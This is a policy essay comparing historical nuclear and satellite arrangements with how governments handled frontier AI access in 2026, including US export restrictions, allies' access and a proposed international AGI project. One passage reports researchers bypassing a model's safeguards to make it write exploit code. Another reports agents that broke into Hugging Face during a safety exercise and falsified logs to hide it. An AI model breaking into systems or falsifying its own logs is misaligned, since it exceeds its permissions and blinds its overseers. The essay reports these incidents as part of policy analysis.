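In 1946, while Truman was refusing to help Britain build reactors, his own State Department published a proposal to put all such plants under an international authority. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They did not believe that inspectors could police a simple promise not to build bombs, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could still do research and generate power with fuel from the authority.

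Any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for, which would make cheating easier to recognise. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

The United States would disclose its secrets in stages: first what other governments needed to judge the plan, then most of the remaining science, then industrial know-how, and finally how to build a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

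Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch made the plan harsher. In a speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only once the control system was working.

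One of the first steps would have been a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union would have revealed important secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable, and Washington could then have walked away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto." Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium supplies, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

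Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, with countries banning atomic weapons and destroying them within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that Gromyko offered no inspections to verify compliance. In November, Stalin approved adding inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

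Each country's plan put most of the early risk on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completed agreement would be worth 2 to each country. If Moscow reveals its sites and Washington then withdraws, Moscow loses 3, because the United States would know where to bomb. Moscow should therefore accept Baruch's sequence only if it thinks Washington is more than 60% likely to finish the process. If Washington destroys its bombs and Moscow cheats, Washington loses 10, so it should accept Gromyko's sequence only if it is more than 83% sure that Moscow will comply. Small steps taken in turn would have required less trust, but a country can't reveal a plant's location in stages.

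Public debate focused on the Security Council veto, which mattered less than the order of steps. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war even without a Council vote. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately found Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic." But Baruch had stressed it so heavily to Americans that he could not easily give it up.

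In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the vote a tribute to the plan's fairness. The vote was weak evidence of fairness, since most of the ten were friendly to the United States. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

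### Did either side mean it?

Some Americans certainly believed in international control of atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report thought it could work. Baruch was at best weakly committed, and preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions. Truman took some interest early in 1946 but lost it by midyear as relations with Moscow worsened, and from then on his administration negotiated mainly for propaganda. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb and wrote much of the original report, later called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

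Stalin was probably no more sincere. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from his personal files to show that he followed the negotiations closely, but concludes that this does not mean he wanted them to succeed. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

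American views on sharing varied with how long people expected the atomic monopoly to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and they proposed an international exchange of scientific information. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years. He wanted the United States to have "the best, the biggest and the most" if atomic weapons were going to exist. This pattern fits Ikenberry's argument that a leading state accepts limits when it expects its lead to fade.

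Groves's estimate had persuaded Truman, but it proved wrong when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The estimate rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's good uranium, so Groves could dismiss critics by saying they did not know the facts. A president deciding whether to share AI might also depend on the people who run the secret projects to estimate the country's lead, and they may have their own reasons to prefer a long lead.

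Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack. The public was tired of war, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. American planners did not know where many of the targets were, and the country had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later. Four years as the only nuclear power did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, partly because it could not build and deliver the weapons quickly enough.

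Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had more than enough reasons to fail. One was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his regime's survival, a problem that Coe and Vaynman later modelled. In 1953 President Eisenhower turned to benefit-sharing instead, through the Atoms for Peace programme. The United States offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build weapons, and an international agency, founded in 1957, was to monitor its use without owning the plants. Some recipients, including India, later used what they had learned to build bombs.

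### Hosting a weapon and deciding its use

Since the 1950s, the United States has stationed nuclear weapons in several countries that belong to NATO, its alliance with Canada and much of Europe. American troops guard the bombs in peacetime, but in a war the US president could release some of them to allied air forces, whose pilots train to drop them.

In a dissertation on why the United States puts nuclear weapons abroad, Sorg finds that it does so in large part to reassure allies and keep them within its sphere of influence, and also to project power. Sorg's data do not support the explanation that the weapons are there to deter attacks on allies. An ally that feels safe has less reason to build its own bomb or make its own arrangement with Moscow, so Washington gains from placing weapons there even if they add little to American military strength.

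A government that hosts American nuclear bombs has only a narrow veto over their use. Germany can refuse to let its pilots drop the bombs, but it cannot use them unless the American president releases them, and it cannot stop American aircraft from dropping American bombs. Britain had a similar arrangement for 60 American Thor missiles between 1958 and 1963. Launching them required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. Britain could block the launch of those 60 missiles, but not of the many others the United States had.

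For a time, American control of the hosted weapons was weaker than it looked. In 1960 a congressional delegation visited bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs, and little more than a young American sentry to stop an unauthorised flight. President Kennedy responded in 1962 by ordering electronic locks on the weapons that required a code from the American chain of command. The locks let the United States keep the weapons on allied soil with less risk of losing control of them.

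The United States also proposed something closer to joint ownership, a Multilateral Force of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles. NATO members would pay for and own the fleet together, and each ship would have sailors from several countries. West Germany, which had promised not to make nuclear weapons, was the keenest supporter. But no missile could be fired without American consent, and the other members would have had no control over the more than 600 missiles of the same type that the United States was building for its own submarines.

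France rejected the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, and Britain, which also had its own bombs, was unenthusiastic. The Soviet Union objected strongly to any German share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for the proposal at the end of 1964. Two years later the allies created a Nuclear Planning Group, in which ministers discuss nuclear policy but cannot overrule the American president. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbade nuclear powers to give anyone else control over nuclear weapons. The United States has always maintained that allies can legally host American nuclear weapons because it keeps control of them unless a war begins.

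### Intelsat

American governments shared more when the technology was mainly civilian. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds that the United States committed to an international system before consulting any partners, although it had the money and technology to build a satellite system alone.

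The United States had several reasons to invite other countries into a satellite communications system. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success in a field where Americans were ahead. A system that reached poor countries would spread American influence there, and would look better if other countries had joined willingly. The likely alternative was a private network built by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mostly the rich countries that made most of the calls. The United States also needed some cooperation, because other governments had to allow ground stations on their territory and help reserve radio frequencies.

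Each member's share of the votes was based on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. This formula favoured the United States because it counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%, however many countries joined.

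Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than a majority. They required the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members could not agree on a budget, a contract or a launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision, but could not block it permanently if those three countries sided with the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

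European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. They bargained as a group and accepted the American terms in return for access to technical information and a promise to renegotiate later, when both sides expected the Europeans to be in a stronger position. The Americans cared most about early choices, particularly the type of satellite, and were willing to give up influence later.

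The new agreement took effect in 1973:

| | Interim agreement of 1964 | Agreement of 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
| Manager of the system | COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Possible, through an agreed procedure |

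The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, unlike its promises to Britain. It had less reason to break this one because it already had the system it wanted, and a partner that felt cheated could have refused to cooperate or later built its own satellites. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. Regional satellites and undersea cables then took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001, by which time the United States had lost much of its political interest in Intelsat because the Cold War had ended.

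America's partners in Intelsat had votes on telephone and television services but no say over anything the American armed forces depended on in a war, which is important for the comparison with AI. Armed forces built separate satellites for their secret communications, and American export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from them. The United States also kept control of its rockets, which could carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites.

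### Who helps others build the bomb?

A few cases cannot show how often governments share dangerous technology, or why. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) statistically analyzed nuclear transfers from 1951 to 2000 to examine which countries that could help others build a bomb did so, and whom they helped. The study covers only what Kroenig calls sensitive assistance to countries without nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* defines this as deliberate state help with weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or the plants that can make it.

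In a talk summarising the research, Kroenig (2010) defines a supplier's power by whether it could invade the recipient. A state that could invade loses more if the recipient gets a bomb. Its threats become less believable, and it may have to intervene in crises it could otherwise prevent. Its protection is also worth less to an ally that can defend itself. A state that could not invade avoids these losses, and may gain if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

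*Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (Good Authority, 2008) reports that data supported three predictions about when states give others nuclear help. States were less likely to help countries over which they had more power, more likely to help countries with which they shared an enemy, and less likely to help anyone if they were vulnerable to pressure from a superpower. Economic motives seemed to matter little. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to give this help.

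For example, France helped Israel develop nuclear weapons between 1959 and 1965. France could not realistically have invaded Israel, and both countries regarded Egypt as an enemy. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but France was building its own and did not depend on the United States enough to stop helping Israel.

Sensitive transfers were rare, so the results depend heavily on the decisions of a few suppliers, especially France and China. States able to invade a recipient also tend to have other traits, such as being close to it or having a worldwide military presence, that could themselves affect nuclear exports. The study also leaves out the closest nuclear partnership, between the United States and Britain, because it covers only assistance to countries without nuclear weapons, and Britain already had the bomb when American help resumed in 1958.

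If the same logic applies to AI, the United States has more to lose than any other state from giving away model weights, because it can use or threaten force in more places. A runner-up has less to lose and may gain if its models help other countries resist American pressure. This would give Beijing a reason to tolerate Chinese companies publishing strong models, although the companies also have commercial reasons to do so.

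### Which cases fit the theory?

The British veto fits the theory well in most respects. Britain got a say over the bomb while the United States wanted British scientists, lost it when it had little left to withhold, and got technical help again once it had built a good substitute. But the theory would not have predicted such a strong veto in 1943, because Roosevelt could probably have got the scientists by conceding less. He may have agreed so readily because the bomb did not exist yet and the two countries were fighting the same enemies.

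The theory also predicts that a leading state will not share control with its main rival, and the Baruch Plan is consistent with this. The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly in principle, but only through a process that it could abandon without losing much. The United States and the Soviet Union later accepted mutual limits, on nuclear tests in 1963 and on missile defences in 1972. By then, each could destroy the other and could enforce a deal by threatening to stop complying itself.

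NATO's arrangements match the prediction for allies that depend on the leading state. The allies got protection, consultation and a veto over a few weapons, while the American president kept the power to use all the others. The American offer of the Multilateral Force fits the prediction less well, since nobody could have compelled Washington to make it. However, American officials feared that West Germany might eventually want its own bomb, which gave the Germans some leverage without making a threat.

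Intelsat is the hardest case for a theory based on threats to explain. The United States gave its allies votes before they had demanded any, and later accepted less than half the votes for itself. Ikenberry's argument explains this better, because the United States expected its lead to shrink and wanted a system others would willingly join. But the case does not show that a leading state would share control of a weapon.

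### Where AI differs

Intelsat's members could vote on civilian satellites because military satellites were separate. A general-purpose AI model has both civilian and military uses, so allies who could vote on it would have a say over something the armed forces use. The United States could avoid this by keeping a separate military version. That arrangement would be closer to Intelsat, but the allies would have to accept having no say over the military version.

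AI also differs from these earlier technologies in who owns it. The American government owned the Manhattan Project, so Roosevelt could promise a veto without asking a company. COMSAT was private, but Congress had created it to carry out an international project, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Today's AI companies have no such mandate, so a president would probably need Congress to pass a law before allies could have votes over their models. Congress might refuse, given that it restricted nuclear sharing with allies in the McMahon Act.

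A model's weights can be copied thousands of times, unlike a bomb stored in a German bunker. Sealed machines that let an ally run a model without copying it would be the nearest equivalent to a locked bomb, but they are not ready. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on control of uranium because a country cannot build a bomb without it, however much it knows. Advanced chips are the best substitute for uranium in controlling AI, though a country needs far fewer of them to run a stolen model than to train a new one.

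AI's civilian value could make sharing easier or harder. In 1946 nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth, and an international authority could have taken over the few existing plants without disrupting much business. Taking over frontier AI would affect companies and customers worldwide. But Forethought argues that very large benefits make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal to an ally. The United States also needs foreign suppliers more for AI than it did for satellites, which gives the Dutch and Taiwanese bargaining power that the Europeans lacked in 1964.

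Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can survive an attack and strike back, additional nuclear weapons are worth much less to it. Such a country therefore has less to fear from limiting them. AI has no obvious level at which a better model stops being useful. The United States could accept equal limits on missiles in the 1970s without becoming much less safe, but equal limits on AI might require it to give up an advantage that was still growing.

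## What have governments done with powerful AI so far?

No government has offered another a veto over its AI like the one Britain had over the atomic bomb. In 2026 the United States and its allies argued about lesser forms of sharing, mainly whether allies could use or test the best American models. The United States and China, meanwhile, began to discuss how to warn each other of accidents. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, so the governments' decisions are clearer than their reasons.

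### The June restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter that led the company to switch off both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the letter was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described how Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model found several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests than before.

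On 26 June the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to important new models, along with computing power to test them.

OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model," according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CNBC then reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who could use their strongest cyber models. The companies had previously chosen those partners themselves, according to The Next Web's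 *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily, although after June a company that refused could expect a letter from the government.

The American government therefore gained influence over who could use these models. Foreign governments gained none.

### What the allies got

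Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, lobbied the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had indicated they would rather lift the restriction for the whole world than for one ally. When they lifted the restriction on Fable, British customers regained access on the same day as everyone else.

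Britain had little to bargain with. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed out that drones and cyber defences now use the most capable models, so the cut-off was a defence problem as well as a commercial one. The government had set up a £500 million fund for British AI developers, but investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May, so a British threat to build a good substitute would have put little pressure on Washington.

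At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed exempting a few "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the partners could have been countries or companies. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that access was in both sides' interest because European and American financial systems are connected. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) also reports that she described Europe as a leading market for industrial AI. She asked for licensed use of the models without any say over them, and she did not threaten to withhold anything.

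Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the American order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September. It may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. NATO is also among the roughly 200 organisations in Anthropic's access programme.

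In late June, while Europeans were still waiting for access, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure critical minerals and other supplies that AI depends on. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which republishes an Axios report, notes that Washington was asking Europe for help with supply chains while restricting Europe's access to the best models. The Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access again.

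Pax Silica does not fit well with the prediction that important suppliers would get more than other allies. The Europeans joined without any known guarantee of access. A few days later, the United States lifted the controls on Fable, but it also lifted them for countries outside Pax Silica, so this was probably not a reward for joining. European governments may have wanted secure supplies for their own industries, or expected better treatment later. If they expected better treatment, they gave up some of their leverage before getting anything firm in return.

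### Who tests a new model first?

Britain's AI Security Institute had a stronger position than most foreign bodies because it was good at testing. It was among the first organisations outside the United States to examine the original Mythos, and it helped attack Fable's safeguards before that model launched. But it depended on companies to share their models voluntarily.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. Mint reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard. An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

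The policy does not seem to have stopped all early testing. That month, the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Mythos 5.1. American agencies may have tested Astra first, in which case both statements could be true.

The White House reversed the request in October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). This restored access for testing, one of the lower degrees of sharing. But the episode showed that the institute's access depended on the White House as well as on the companies.

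### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical except that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence."

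If the channel works, the two governments will share information about accidents, which is the lowest degree of sharing. VOA, the American broadcaster, gives examples of incidents that might qualify. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health site. If a similar agent shut down a hospital in Shanghai, Beijing would urgently need to know whether it was under attack.

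Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Neither government had publicly explained by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

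Trump made clear that he did not want to go much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, while most outside estimates put it at six to nine months. His remark closely matches what the theory predicts for a leading state facing its main rival. Politicians have reasons to sound tough in front of reporters, but the administration's actions were consistent with what he said. On 16 November, three days before the two leaders met again, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

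It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Under the September announcement, an "exchange" was due by then, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to go further and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to coverage of his 10 November speech in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. News coverage of the summit described no separate session of officials or technical experts.

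### A promise about human control

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act alone in "major military actions." VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control.

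Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Biden in November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced it in a statement and the Chinese summary repeated the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The 2026 agreement covers far more weapons, but the only public evidence for it is an interview with the US treasury secretary.

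It may also require little change, because Bessent did not define a major action, and a commander who approves a machine's target in two seconds is technically involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make. Other governments could hardly tell from a missile strike how carefully an officer had considered it.

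Neither government seems to regard the promise as a reason to build less military AI. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent called the AI race and human control of weapons "two very different" matters and insisted that the United States must stay ahead. The promise would amount to mutual restraint if both armies kept it.

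### What China offers other countries

Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their strongest models, while American companies mostly keep theirs private. American export controls cannot restrict these Chinese models, and anyone could still download Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 while Fable was switched off. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders mentioned it in an open letter arguing that the American ban hurt defenders without removing much danger. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, although they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

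A foreign ministry that downloads Kimi, a Chinese model, controls its own copy but gains no say over Chinese AI in general. Published weights are also hard for any government to regulate. CEPS, a research institute in Brussels, notes that European law requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU, which does little good once people are sharing copies of the weights (CEPS, 2026).

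While China is behind in AI, Beijing has reason to let Chinese companies publish strong models, but the companies also want customers, so it is hard to know how much of this openness is government policy. If Beijing allows it because China is behind, it would have more reason to keep the weights in China once a Chinese model took the lead, so its response then would be good evidence of its motives. It has already proposed export controls on AI technologies, which would let officials refuse some transfers abroad.

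China has also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, and the government suggested basing it in Shanghai. Beijing presented it as a way to coordinate rules and spread AI's benefits, particularly to poorer countries. Members might get a say in common standards, but the proposal did not offer them votes over Chinese companies' models or Chinese weapons. The organisation would also give China influence over the rules while giving up little, since Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

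### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Since 2014, governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so any government can block an agreement. The United States and Russia have long resisted a binding treaty. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to conclude one by 2026. In November 2026 he was still calling for a ban, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

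The consensus rule gives every state, from Costa Rica to the United States, the same veto, but only over the text of a treaty. If Costa Rica uses its veto, the United States keeps its weapons and faces no new rules. A ban would limit what armies may do, and a strict one might matter a great deal in a war, but each government would still control its own AI, including the general-purpose models that help plan attacks.

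### Why did Washington hold back?

The leading state's wish to keep the benefits for itself could explain much of this record, but so could a sincere fear that someone would steal or misuse the models. The companies' own interests and the administration's months-long fight with Anthropic may also have played a part.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the spoils | American organisations got Mythos back first, and Britain got no exemption | Foreigners could still buy other strong American models, and Fable returned within three weeks |
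| Fear of theft or misuse | A report of a bypass came before the ban, and a new filter came before its end | Weaker models that could do the same thing stayed on sale |
| Company interests | Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and needed to settle with the government | Both companies would have preferred wider releases |
| Hostility to Anthropic | The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk | The government also asked OpenAI to limit a release |

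The fear of misuse was at least reasonable. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test. An administration that learned this would want time to repair its systems before even friendly foreigners had the model. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites a source who said there were suspicions that a group linked to China had obtained Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their discussions of the ban.

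The Commerce Department used export law for the order, which it can apply quickly to foreigners but which gives it much less power over Americans at home. Officials worried only about misuse might have used that law because it was available, even though an American criminal can bypass a safeguard as easily as a foreign one. The order's focus on foreigners therefore doesn't prove that Washington wanted to keep an advantage.

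The administration was also hostile to Anthropic. In February it had told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked one of the measures that followed and an appeals court upheld another. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied that this dispute had anything to do with the June order. He blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the weakness, while Anthropic said it had seen only minor findings. Hostility toward Anthropic is unlikely to explain the wider policy, since OpenAI faced limits too, but it may have made Anthropic's treatment harsher.

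Company interests are the weakest explanation for the restrictions, since companies earn more by selling to more people, but those interests may explain some of the delays. In April, before Washington imposed any controls, Anthropic decided to limit Mythos to a small group. ENISA waited until September for a model that Anthropic had first offered around the end of May. The export ban and negotiations over the terms both contributed to that delay, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each added.

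Better evidence would come from cases in which these motives lead to different decisions. If the government fears misuse, it should let a careful ally have a model once American agencies have repaired the flaws that the model finds. If it wants to keep an advantage, it will keep delaying after the repairs, or ask for something unrelated in return, such as a trade concession. Differences in how the government treats equally dangerous models could also be evidence. A ban on a model that helps foreign companies compete but is no use to hackers would strongly suggest that the government wants to keep an economic advantage. To judge the companies' role, one would need to know who asked for each delay, so the government would have to publish its decisions and reasons.

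On the present evidence, fear of misuse seems the best explanation for when the June ban began and ended. It explains the treatment of allies less well, since the British institute had already helped to test Fable and was an unlikely source of misuse. The October reversal is some evidence that Washington did not mean to shut Britain out permanently. Fear of misuse and the wish to stay ahead are both reasons to keep models from China, so a refusal to share them doesn't show which motive matters more. If Washington also refused to exchange safety tests that would help China prevent accidents without helping it build better AI, the most likely reason would be that it valued its lead more than reducing a danger to both countries.

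### Can Europe say no?

None of these decisions gave another state shared control of American or Chinese AI. The European Union has the strongest claim to a say, because European law lets it set conditions for selling a model in Europe, even if an American company makes it. In the spring, when Anthropic had not yet given EU institutions access to Mythos, a Commission spokesman said that the EU would obtain it if necessary once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

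ENISA got Mythos 5 the month after those powers began, but the law may have made little difference, because Anthropic had made its first offer before then and ENISA still did not get version 5.1. The EU's power also covers only its own market, so a European ban would not stop the American armed forces from using a model.

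## Is there an arrangement that a leading state would accept?

Researchers have designed several arrangements that would give other states more than the United States offered in 2026. They range from joint ownership of a single AI project to a treaty against building superintelligence. The United States would accept one only if it expected to do better under it than alone. Other states would want a real say in return for joining, and both sides would have to consider whether the deal could last if the American lead kept growing.

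### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan for joint ownership is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. It borrows from Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States began with a majority of the votes. The United States would found the project with four countries it already shares intelligence with (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and its members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

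MacAskill wants no single country to control superintelligence. A developer without close rivals could also pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing its lead. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan is meant to get most of these benefits while giving other countries influence over only a few decisions.

The United States would own 52 of every 100 shares, and the other eight founders would own a total of 15. Ten would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had not attacked members or trained frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote.

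Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on its goals, such as a rule that it must not be loyal to any one country or person.

| Decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The United States alone | The United States alone |
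| Major | The United States and at least five other founders, if they and their supporters have two-thirds of the votes | The United States alone, any four other founders, or members with more than a third of the votes |

The four chip countries could therefore veto a major decision together, and so could the four English-speaking partners, but no ally could do so alone. Washington would need support from both groups to win.

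The draft treaty at the end of the plan omits the founders' condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Whether the United States could pass major decisions alone would therefore depend on who bought the 23 shares on sale. If countries bought them all, the United States would have 52% of the votes and would need almost 15 percentage points more from others. Shares owned by companies carry no votes, so if companies bought all 23, the United States would hold 67.5% of the 77 remaining votes, enough to pass every major decision alone. (This assumes that the treaty requires two-thirds of the shares that can vote, and that the ten shares for countries in good standing can vote. If those ten could not, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23.) A Dutch negotiator should therefore insist on putting the founders' condition in the treaty.

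Imposing penalties for breaking the agreement also counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. Military operations are not listed as major decisions, so once the members had agreed to deploy a model, the United States could presumably decide alone how to use it in a war.

Votes would mean little if the American government could seize the project's data centres. Forethought therefore suggests putting half the computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the weights so that unlocking them required at least six founders. One way to do this, Shamir's secret sharing, encodes the key in a curve and gives each founder one point on it. Any six points determine the curve, while five leave every possible key equally likely.

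Six founders could unlock the model without the United States, so Washington would probably demand that its own share of the key be required. The project would also have to decrypt the model to run it, and half the computers would be on American soil, so American officials could take the working copy unless sealed hardware protected it. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse the shutdown switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the United States owned the chips on its soil and its partners owned the rest, the partners could halve the project's computing power but could not stop it.

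### What Washington would gain

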